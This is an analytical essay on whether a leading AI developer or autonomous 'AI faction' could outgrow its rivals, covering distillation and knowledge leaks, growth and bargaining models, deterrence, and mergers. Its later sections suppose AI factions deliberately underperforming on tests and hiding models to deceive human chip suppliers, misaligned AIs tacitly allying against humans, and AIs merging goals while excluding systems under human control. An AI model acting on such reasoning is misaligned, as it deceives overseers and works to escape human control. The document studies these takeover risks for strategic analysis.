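### A record from a time of human research

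Nearly all these measurements come from a time when people still did much of the research. At OpenAI, coding agents worked fewer hours than people until June 2026, and Raman and colleagues' data end only three months later. So they can't show how a lead changes once AI does most of the work.

Enormous investment, fast-growing revenue and hundreds of millions of users have not let any developer pull far ahead of its closest rivals, which counts against the idea that leads in AI have been running away all along. The recent acceleration at Anthropic has not yet produced an obvious break in the public rankings either. If feedback from AI research already favours the leader, then either copying and rivals' own research have roughly kept up with it, or the gap is widening among models that outsiders can't test.

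Convergence so far is weaker evidence about what comes next. In the earlier toy model of spillover, a lead can shrink for years and then widen once growth outpaces the catch-up rate, so both believers in runaway leads and sceptics could have expected the record of 2024 to 2026. The two views differ more clearly on what should happen as agents take over research. Sceptics would expect lags in months to shrink roughly in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress becomes several times as fast but the lag, the figure usually reported, stays at four to seven months, the gap in capability will grow.

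The record is probably most useful for estimating where AI factions would start. If factions grew out of today's leading developers, the strongest few might start with capabilities only weeks or a few months apart, and several others might be less than a year behind. The leader would probably face several rivals with similar models at first, though some would have far fewer chips.

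## How knowledge leaks from a leader and whether it could be stopped

AI developers have stayed within months of each other partly because followers learn from leaders' publications and products, from people who change jobs, and sometimes from theft. A leading AI faction could close some of these channels much more easily than a company can.

### What each channel carries

The easiest thing for a rival to copy is the knowledge that something works. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, each takes a month to test, and only one succeeds. A developer that tries them one after another needs 5.5 months on average, while a rival that has seen which one succeeded needs one month. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem.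 Davidson thinks that this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals get the whole model and can study its design or train it further. Leaders seldom release their best models this way, so open weights mostly help followers learn from each other. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Some had started building large models only after DeepSeek. American open models can lag further behind than Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models in early December, compared with 93 days for Kimi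 K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

People who change employers carry methods in their heads. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) that an important training method may fit into a single sentence. Former employees can also bring unwritten practical know-how, but the new employer still has to train its own model.

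Spies can steal the same methods, as well as training data, chip designs or the model itself. Stealing a model gives the thief its abilities without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The cases Toner describes involved less valuable information. In 2023 an intruder read internal messages at OpenAI. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about chips. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. Toner adds that stolen chip designs are of little use without access to an advanced chip plant.

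Followers can also use a leader's model as a research assistant. It can write their code and plan their experiments without revealing how the leader built it. This help starts on the day of release and ends when the leader cuts off access, whereas followers can keep using a stolen method.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation saves a follower computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. The blogger addxorrol (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and its developer trains it on the successful attempts. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time needs 100 attempts, on average, for each success. If it first learns from a stronger model's solutions and its success rate rises to 20 percent, it needs only five, so the same chips produce 20 times as many successes to learn from.

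*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes how a follower can also have the stronger model invent practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's answers. A weak model can check a sum, but judging whether a large program still works after a complete rewrite takes a strong one. None of these uses copies the whole model. Toner describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some stages of training, with the follower still doing its own work on the others.

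In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it also accused the technology company Alibaba. In October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, another American think tank, put the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more.

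Lambert estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The table applies the same average number of tokens per exchange to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at Lambert's average |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion |
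| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |

CNAS compares these amounts with the examples DeepSeek used to teach R1 by imitation, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of the 150 to 400 billion tokens would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be only 8 to 21 times as large. The companies' shares were also far from equal. Compared with the R1 dataset, MiniMax's share would be about 20 to 50 times as large, and DeepSeek's would be smaller.

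These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service. According to Just Security, OpenAI has made similar accusations, reporting that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used outside services to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

### Do Chinese developers still depend on it?

In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens", MeriTalk reports. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' joint advisory as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

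Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is the main evidence on the other side. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert argues that distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little at most, and that Moonshot succeeded by getting data, algorithms and tools right. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who thinks distillation alone could not explain the results. The Information reports that Kimi K3 ranked above GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on one of Arena's coding leaderboards. A model that only imitated its teachers would be unlikely to beat them, though it could learn from several teachers and then improve through its own practice.

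Moonshot's small share of the reported exchanges fits Lambert's view, but it doesn't rule out indirect help. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from the distilled model. Moonshot could therefore have benefited from exchanges that Anthropic attributed to another developer.

Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that this could be because programming skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers give priority to skills that customers pay for. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Distillation was under way by late 2024, so it did not keep the gap from widening again, though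 the gap might have grown more without it.

A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that full-size training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence so far shows that several companies considered distillation worth a lot of trouble, but not how far behind they would be without it.

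### What would happen if the leader slowed down?

How much China's AI progress depends on leaks matters for plans to slow American AI development. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and help from American models. They argue that people should ask how large the gap between the two countries would be if the United States slowed down, instead of how large it is today.

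Gan's model of copying shows why the split between a follower's own research and its copying matters. Suppose a leader gains 2 points of capability a month and two followers are each 10 points behind. The first follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and closes 18 percent of the gap each month by copying. The second gains 1.8 points a month from its own research and closes only 2 percent of the gap by copying. Both currently gain 2 points a month, so an observer would see two identical gaps.

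If the leader halves its speed, the first follower closes to about 4.4 points behind and stays there. The second follower overtakes the leader after about 11 months. A slowdown is therefore much safer against a rival that depends on copying.

At least part of China's progress is homegrown. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with so few chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently, and they would keep what they learn even if American developers cut off access. But distillation also lets a company do more with fewer chips, so we can't tell from low spending whether efficiency or distillation contributed more.

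tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its effect may be large and it looks easier to stop than the other channels. It would be much harder to make researchers forget what they learned at an American company.

### Attempts to stop distillation

The White House responded to the accusations in an April 2026 memo, promising to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate against them. Writers at Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the promised measures disappointing. That same month, a House committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish the companies responsible for the campaigns.

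Developers had already tightened access to their models, with limited success. ASIS reports that House investigators found Chinese companies still getting in through proxies, resellers and intermediaries in other countries. Their use can be hard to tell apart from normal use. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, over about 45 days, to almost 25,000 accounts. If every account was active throughout, each averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might have.

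No single company sees all the traffic, because many customers use American models through cloud providers such as Amazon, which promises not to share their questions and answers with the models' developers. Distillers also adapt quickly. According to CNAS, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Toner warns that many stricter checks would also block legitimate customers, and that a narrow focus on distillation could draw attention away from more serious threats, such as the theft of whole models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies' own defences are necessary but aren't enough without government help. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead see the campaign against distillation as a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about Chinese progress.

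These measures will probably make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. An AI faction could end distillation by not letting outsiders use its models, but it would lose the income from selling access.

### Davidson's case that technology keeps spreading

Davidson expects technology to keep spreading after AGI because the leading country's companies will want to sell it. If the United States leads, several American AI companies will compete for foreign customers. A ban on foreign sales would cost them a lot of revenue, and those customers might buy from Chinese competitors instead.

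Physical products would also spread knowledge. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to keep other countries from ever getting a new chip, phone or robot, and their engineers could take it apart. Foreign factories would also make much of the new technology, as in his example of robots built in Germany.

To prevent all these leaks, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Its economy would be smaller as a result, though its share of world output might grow. Davidson thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is a small group seizing power and having obedient AI systems run the government and the economy.

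An AI faction would be more like that small group than like the United States. If its members really share a goal, none of them will sell the faction's technology for private profit, which removes one of Davidson's main reasons for expecting leaks. But a faction without its own factories still has to tell someone else how to build its machines. And if two factions are equally advanced, each may sell to a weaker third faction to keep the other from getting the business.

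### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that secrets would last longer relative to the pace of research, objected that people copy technology at human speed. Suppose engineers need six months to take apart and reproduce a foreign product. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as today, it makes 50 years of progress at today's pace in those six months, so the copy is obsolete before it is finished.

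Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since copying starts with more clues. If AI made both 100 times as fast, the engineers would finish copying in less than two days and be no further behind than they are now.

Davidson had assumed that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader whose rivals had much weaker systems. If the follower's AI made copying only 10 times as fast, reproducing the product would take about 18 days, during which the leader would make five years of progress.

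Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying might well be too slow to close such a gap. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, after which followers would have nearly equal AI and could still catch up if building the new industry took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so that the leader would already control more than half of the productive economy by then.

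Kokotajlo's second argument is that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know any important secrets. Foreign agents can't get jobs on a research staff made up entirely of AIs, and Kokotajlo thinks preventing leaks from the AIs would be much easier than preventing leaks from a whole industry of people. A leader that is further ahead would also be better at defending against hackers.

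Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted they had ever mattered as much as selling and publishing. He thought OpenAI's announcement and sale of o1 helped its rivals more than anything a spy might have found. Kokotajlo agreed that the leader would make and sell products abroad. Davidson added that others could use their money to buy AI and new technology. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep the best of both in house and sell only the second best, which would still be far better than anything its rivals had.

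Kokotajlo's argument about human secret-holders is probably stronger for AI factions than his argument about speed. It applies from the start to any faction that uses no human researchers, whereas the speed argument requires an extreme acceleration and a follower with clearly weaker AI. But the secret-holder argument also assumes that the AIs are loyal to their faction. If different models work together only because each benefits, one could defect to a rival and might take everything it knows with it.

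### What secrecy costs the leader

As Christiano pointed out, a leader that stops selling its AI has less money for chips. Suppose three factions start out equal. If the leader sells its AI, it grows by 60 percent a year, and a rival that learns from it grows by 50 percent. If the leader keeps its AI to itself, it grows by 40 percent a year and the rival by 20 percent. After three years the leader is 1.6 times the rival's size, compared with 1.2 times if it had kept selling.

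If the third faction has its own customers and grows by 50 percent a year whatever the leader does, it ends up 1.2 times the size of the secretive leader. Secrecy therefore works best when all the leader's rivals depend on the leader.

Leaks also reduce the revenue a leader gives up by refusing to sell. If a follower can soon offer nearly the same thing for less, each sale brings the leader less revenue. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than competing models and put pressure on American developers' prices. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, nevertheless expects the leading American developers to be fine.

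A leader can avoid much of the cost of secrecy by selling only its second-best model, but it has to be far enough ahead. If it leads by eight months and sells a model that is five months old, its product is still three months ahead of the competition. A leader that is only two months ahead can't wait that long, because its rivals would have the better product. Secrecy therefore costs less as a lead grows, so a lead can reinforce itself even if research has constant returns. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that imitation may hold a leader back less the further ahead it is.

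A secretive leader also learns less from others. Customers find faults and new uses that a developer might miss, and outside researchers can't suggest improvements to a model they can't examine. Some suppliers also have knowledge the leader needs. In Davidson's example, ASML could refuse bad terms from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent leader could buy ASML or build its own machines with help from ASML's suppliers. Davidson expected this to take many months, because ASML had built its own factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

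### Signs that less is leaking

The clearest sign that less knowledge was leaking would be a longer delay between a leader showing a new ability and its rivals reproducing it. But even a constant delay, such as the four months rivals took after o1, gives the leader a bigger advantage as progress speeds up. Copying can therefore become too slow to keep a lead from widening even though every channel for leaks stays open.

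A crackdown on distillation would provide another test. In the example of the two followers, suppose the leader keeps its original speed and new restrictions halve the rate of copying. After a year, the gap grows from 10 points to 16.6 for the follower that depends on copying, but only to 11.1 for the one with mostly homegrown capability. Chinese models could provide such evidence in 2027. But the United States also tightened its chip controls in November 2026, so a growing lag alone would not show which restriction caused it. The distillation crackdown would be a more likely cause if the lag grew mainly in skills that are easy to distil, or among companies that had lost access to American models but not to chips.

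A fall in the number of fraudulent accounts would be weak evidence that less knowledge was leaking, because distillers might have become better at hiding. A growing gap between a leader's internal models and the ones it sells would be stronger evidence, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Outsiders rarely see this gap today. Toner recommends that developers disclose their models' test results and how far AI has automated their research, and notes that this information overlaps very little with their trade secrets. Such disclosures could let governments see whether a leader was pulling away in private without giving its rivals the means to catch up.

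## When the other factions can no longer balance the leader

A faction that sees a leader pulling away has only a limited time to respond. If the leader holds a share s of all resources, its odds are s/(1 − s), meaning its resources divided by everyone else's combined. If its continuously compounded growth rate exceeds everyone else's by a constant d, the logarithm of these odds rises by d each year:

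ln[s/(1 − s)] = ln[s₀/(1 − s₀)] + d·t

A leader that starts with 20 percent of all resources has odds of 1 to 4, and it holds half once its odds are 1 to 1. Reaching that point takes ln 4 / d, or about 1.39/d years. A d of 0.1 could mean that the leader grows by 15 percent a year and the others by 5 percent, while a d of 1.4 could mean that the leader doubles every three months and the others every six.

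| Leader's share rises from 20% to | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 14 years | 3.5 years | 12 months |
| 75% | 25 years | 6.2 years | 21 months |
| 90% | 36 years | 9 years | 31 months |

In a runaway lead, the growth gap d rises over time. If it starts at 0.1 and grows by 20 percent a year, the leader reaches half in less than seven years instead of 14. Followers who extrapolate from the present gap will therefore overestimate how much time they have.

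The formula also shows how long sabotage would delay the leader. Destroying half of the leader's resources halves its odds, which sets it back by 0.69/d years. That is about seven years if d is 0.1 and about six months if d is 1.4. To hold back the faster leader, the others would have to destroy half of its resources twice a year.

### Defence and deterrence

Half of all resources is the right threshold only if power is proportional to resources and the other factions pool everything they have. If each unit they use for defence offsets three units of attack, the leader needs three times their combined resources, or 75 percent of the total. If attack has a threefold advantage instead, 25 percent is enough, and a leader that starts at 20 percent reaches that share in three years when d is 0.1 and in less than three months when d is 1.4.

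The political scientist James Fearon expects AI to favour defence in land warfare, because attackers must cross open ground while better sensors and weapons track them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he makes the stronger claim that nuclear weapons can protect even a much weaker state. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

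Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could take this protection away. To disarm a rival in a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once, with no way to test the plan beforehand. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country.

A deterrent can even become more effective as the leader grows. Consider a leader with 80 units that could seize a rival's 20, but would lose half of its own if the rival retaliated. It would expect to gain from attacking only if it thought retaliation was less than 50 percent likely. If the leader has 95 units and the rival 5, the threshold falls to about 11 percent. This assumes that the rival can still destroy half of a much larger opponent.

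Fearon's argument concerns states that already have nuclear weapons and want to protect their cities. An AI faction might start without such weapons, and its rival might have no population to threaten. A deadly germ would harm the rival only through the human workers it still needed. The faction would probably have to threaten chips, chip plants and power stations, which take years to replace. A leader could weaken that threat by spreading spare hardware over many sites, perhaps including some in space. A deterrent also protects only what a faction already owns, so the leader could keep growing and claim resources that belong to nobody.

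### Promises a rising faction can't keep

War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One of its answers is a commitment problem. A rising power may sincerely want to promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining side may therefore attack while it still can because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to attack.

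Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. If war destroys a share w of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ, a patient declining side does better by attacking at once when

Δ·(1 − w) > w

If war destroys 20 percent, the chance of victory has to jump by more than 25 percentage points to lead to war. A rise from 30 to 60 percent would be enough, but a rise from 30 to 50 percent would not.

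Whether the followers attack depends on how far power shifts before the two sides can renegotiate. Suppose the leader's chance of victory equals its share of resources. If d is 1.4, that chance rises from 20 to 50 percent in a year. If the factions could revise their agreement only once a year, the followers would attack. If they could revise it every month, the leader's chance would never rise by more than about three percentage points between revisions, and the followers would rather accept a slightly worse deal each month than fight. AI factions might bargain fast enough to keep the peace, but these concessions would gradually end the followers' ability to balance the leader.

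A single concession can also shift power suddenly. Powell's example is territory with a mountain pass or river that gives its owner a military advantage. Among AI factions, the equivalent might be the only company that makes a crucial chipmaking machine.

Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leading AI faction could give its rivals chips or share its best model with them, though this would give up part of the lead it was trying to protect.

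*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a country that developed superintelligence alone a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If it did, nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. The essay suggests that lie detection might make such promises believable, or that a superintelligence might do so by refusing to help its own country overpower others. The second idea doesn't work for an AI faction, because the superintelligence would be the one making the promise.

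Scholars disagree about how often these pressures lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but thinks the preventive motive usually combines with other causes. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely. They think a country that already had AGI would be more likely to start one to keep its monopoly than its rivals would be to start one to prevent that monopoly. If this is true of AI factions, the followers may have more to fear from an early attack than the leader does.

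### Why followers may wait too long

A follower that acts against the leader uses its own resources, but all the followers benefit. Suppose each of four followers can spend 10 units to lower the leader's chance of domination by 5 percentage points, and each would lose 100 units if the leader won. Spending those 10 units reduces the group's expected losses by 20 units but the spender's own by only 5, so each follower would rather leave it to the others. A follower that does spend also falls behind those that keep reinvesting. If the followers use only half of their combined resources against the leader, it can match them with a third of the total instead of half. Starting from a 20 percent share, the leader reaches that point in half the time.

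Followers may also misjudge who is ahead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince the Russians of this, because they had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its plans would have made the plans less likely to succeed. AI may make such errors more common. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable a developer's unreleased models are.

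The opposite mistake is to attack a rival that isn't about to pull ahead. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who use the 2003 Iraq War as an example. The American government believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not. Followers that need strong evidence before acting will avoid such mistakes, but will also act later. In the RAND simulation, late action against a leader with self-improving technology usually failed.

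Proposals for countries differ on how to handle a leader that rivals can no longer balance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess a plan called "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead making a country resilient enough to withstand a rival's progress. Sabotage delays a fast-growing leader only briefly. Resilience works for longer if defence takes few resources, but it doesn't stop the leader's share from growing.

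### Could a winning coalition hold together?

The prospect of later splits might discourage factions from joining a coalition to outgrow the rest. If each winning majority kept leaving its minority behind, a group of 100 equal parties would shrink to 51, 26, 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Each party would start with a 51 percent chance of surviving the first split but only a 2 percent chance of being one of the last two.

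Davidson considers a shared ideology and a strong government the most convincing safeguards against this, but Forethought gives two other reasons why a coalition might form. Its members might accept the risk, as people do when they stage a coup, or they might use AI to bind themselves never to split again.

Goals could matter more among AI factions. An insatiable faction values a 2 percent chance of half of all resources as much as a certain 1 percent, so the danger of later splits is no reason for it to stay out. A faction that can be satisfied would prefer the certain 1 percent. Suppose there are 1,000 units in total and its satisfaction from c units is 1 − 1/c. A certain 10 units would give it 90 percent of what it wants, while a 2 percent chance of 500 units would give it only about 2 percent on average. Such factions have good reason to defend the existing division, unless they can make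 a binding agreement.

### Merging instead of fighting

AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and employees serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid that difficulty by giving control of their resources to a third AI that they build to pursue a compromise between their goals.

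A merger would also solve the commitment problem, because later changes in power would no longer matter. In the example where the leader's chance of victory is about to rise from 30 to 60 percent and war destroys 20 percent of the total, if the follower attacked now, it could expect 56 percent of the original total and the leader 24 percent. Both would do better with a merger that gave the leader's goals between 24 and 44 percent of the weight. If the follower could not attack in time, the leader would have little reason to accept such a small share.

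Mergers could help either the leader or its rivals. If a leader with 40 percent of all resources faces three rivals with 20 percent each, the rivals can outweigh it by merging, which would also end free-riding among them. But the leader can reach 60 percent by merging with just one rival, so it can offer that rival especially good terms. The rivals' coalition is therefore fragile until their merger is complete.

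Merging might be hard. An AI's goals may be spread through a neural network rather than written down where others can inspect and combine them. A faction could also hide copies of itself or some of its chips before the merger and break the agreement later. People find it harder to hide from punishment because each has only one body. The factions could build the successor together and inspect it at every step, but each would still have to check that the other had handed over everything.

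If merging works, humans could lose a protection that some economists have hoped for. Robin Hanson suggested that people might live like retirees among far more capable robots, because the laws the robots needed for themselves would also protect human property. Wei Dai objects in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs with merged goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai adds that an AI that let people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that didn't. An AI under human control could therefore be left out of the agreement that divided up the world.

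### How AI factions differ from states and companies

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that large, rapid shifts in economic power between states are extremely rare. The history of states therefore offers few examples of power shifting as fast as it might among AI factions. Several other differences between states and AI factions affect whether a leader can become too strong for the others to balance.

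Exact copying mostly favours the leader. A state that conquers a territory has to govern people who may resist, and a company that grows has to train new staff. An AI faction that captures or buys a compatible chip can run a copy of its best worker on it almost immediately, so gains in hardware quickly lead to further gains. But copying also makes a weak faction hard to destroy completely, because a hidden copy could start again if it found enough chips.

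A follower can narrow the leader's advantage by stealing its model weights. Suppose the leader has four times as many chips as its only rival, and each chip does four times as much work because the leader's model is better. The leader then has 94 percent of their combined output. If the rival steals the model, the leader's share falls to 80 percent at once. But an AI faction takes a risk that a company doesn't, because the stolen model may still have the leader's goals. If the follower uses it without retraining it, the model could work for the leader from inside the follower's data centres.

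Hardware owned by humans helps whichever faction the owners choose to supply. If they sell to the highest bidder, they will usually supply the leader, but they can favour the follower if they want to preserve a balance. This option has no equivalent in a contest between states that own their own territory and factories.

Several factions could descend from the same model. They would probably find it easier to predict each other and might have similar goals, which would help a coalition of followers whose members were all related. But a follower more closely related to the leader than to its allies might be the first to change sides. Related factions could also share security flaws, so a weakness that one found in itself might let it attack the others. The leader would have more computing power to search for such flaws, although a follower would need to find only one.

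Stable goals probably also favour the leader. Empires have lost ground because new rulers or voters had other priorities, and companies have lost ground because their founders retired. A faction whose goals never changed could keep reinvesting and guarding its secrets for as long as necessary. But stable goals would not make its promises more reliable. In Fearon's model, two sides that understand each other perfectly and whose motives never change can still end up at war.

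### Supplying the weaker side

While humans control the supply of chips, they could try to maintain the balance themselves. Suppose a faction's power equals its stock of chips multiplied by the quality of its model. If humans stopped selling chips to the leader while its rivals' stocks grew 2.5-fold a year, as total sales of AI chips recently have, the leader's stock would shrink by 60 percent a year relative to theirs. That would offset a 2.5-fold annual gain in the quality of the leader's model relative to its rivals' models. If the relative gain were fourfold, the leader would still pull ahead.

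Humans would also need some control over chips they had already sold. In a chapter on competition between companies and countries, Miles Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on meeting safety and security standards, with off-switches that could remotely disable the chips of anyone who breaks the rules. Kreps and colleagues also include Brundage's suggestion that inspectors account for how large amounts of computing power are used, to limit how much is hidden. These measures could show which faction was growing fastest, but the off-switches would have to withstand attacks from the AI systems running on the chips.

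Withholding chips stops working once the leader can make its own. Humans could then keep the factions balanced only by helping the leader's rivals grow, and the help required would increase quickly. Suppose the leader and a follower have 50 units each, and the leader grows by 100 percent a year and the follower by 60 percent, continuously compounded. The follower needs an extra 20 units a year at first to stay level, and this amount doubles about every eight months. If human-run factories can supply 100 units a year at first and increase that by 30 percent a year, they can keep the two level for only about 2.3 years.

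Control of hardware could also change hands before the leader builds any chip plants. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two developers begin 2027 only a month behind the leader. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the scenario suggests that AIs would take direct control of resources once they had enough military power on their side to stop others from taking those resources. Human owners might then still have legal title to the chips but no way to withhold them.

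Factions would have reasons to deceive their suppliers, too. A faction that expected humans to help the weaker side would gain by appearing weak, whereas a state usually wants its rivals to believe it is strong. The faction might deliberately perform badly on tests or hide its best model. Suppliers that were fooled could end up strengthening the leader.

The factions might also stop competing while humans still owned every chip. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses how superintelligent AIs might reach an understanding without communicating. Each knows how the others reason, sees that they would all gain by conspiring against humans, and expects the others to reach the same conclusion. It is uncertain whether real systems could do this. If they could, humans could not rely on keeping the factions similar in size and preventing them from communicating,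 because chips supplied to the weaker faction would strengthen the whole alliance.
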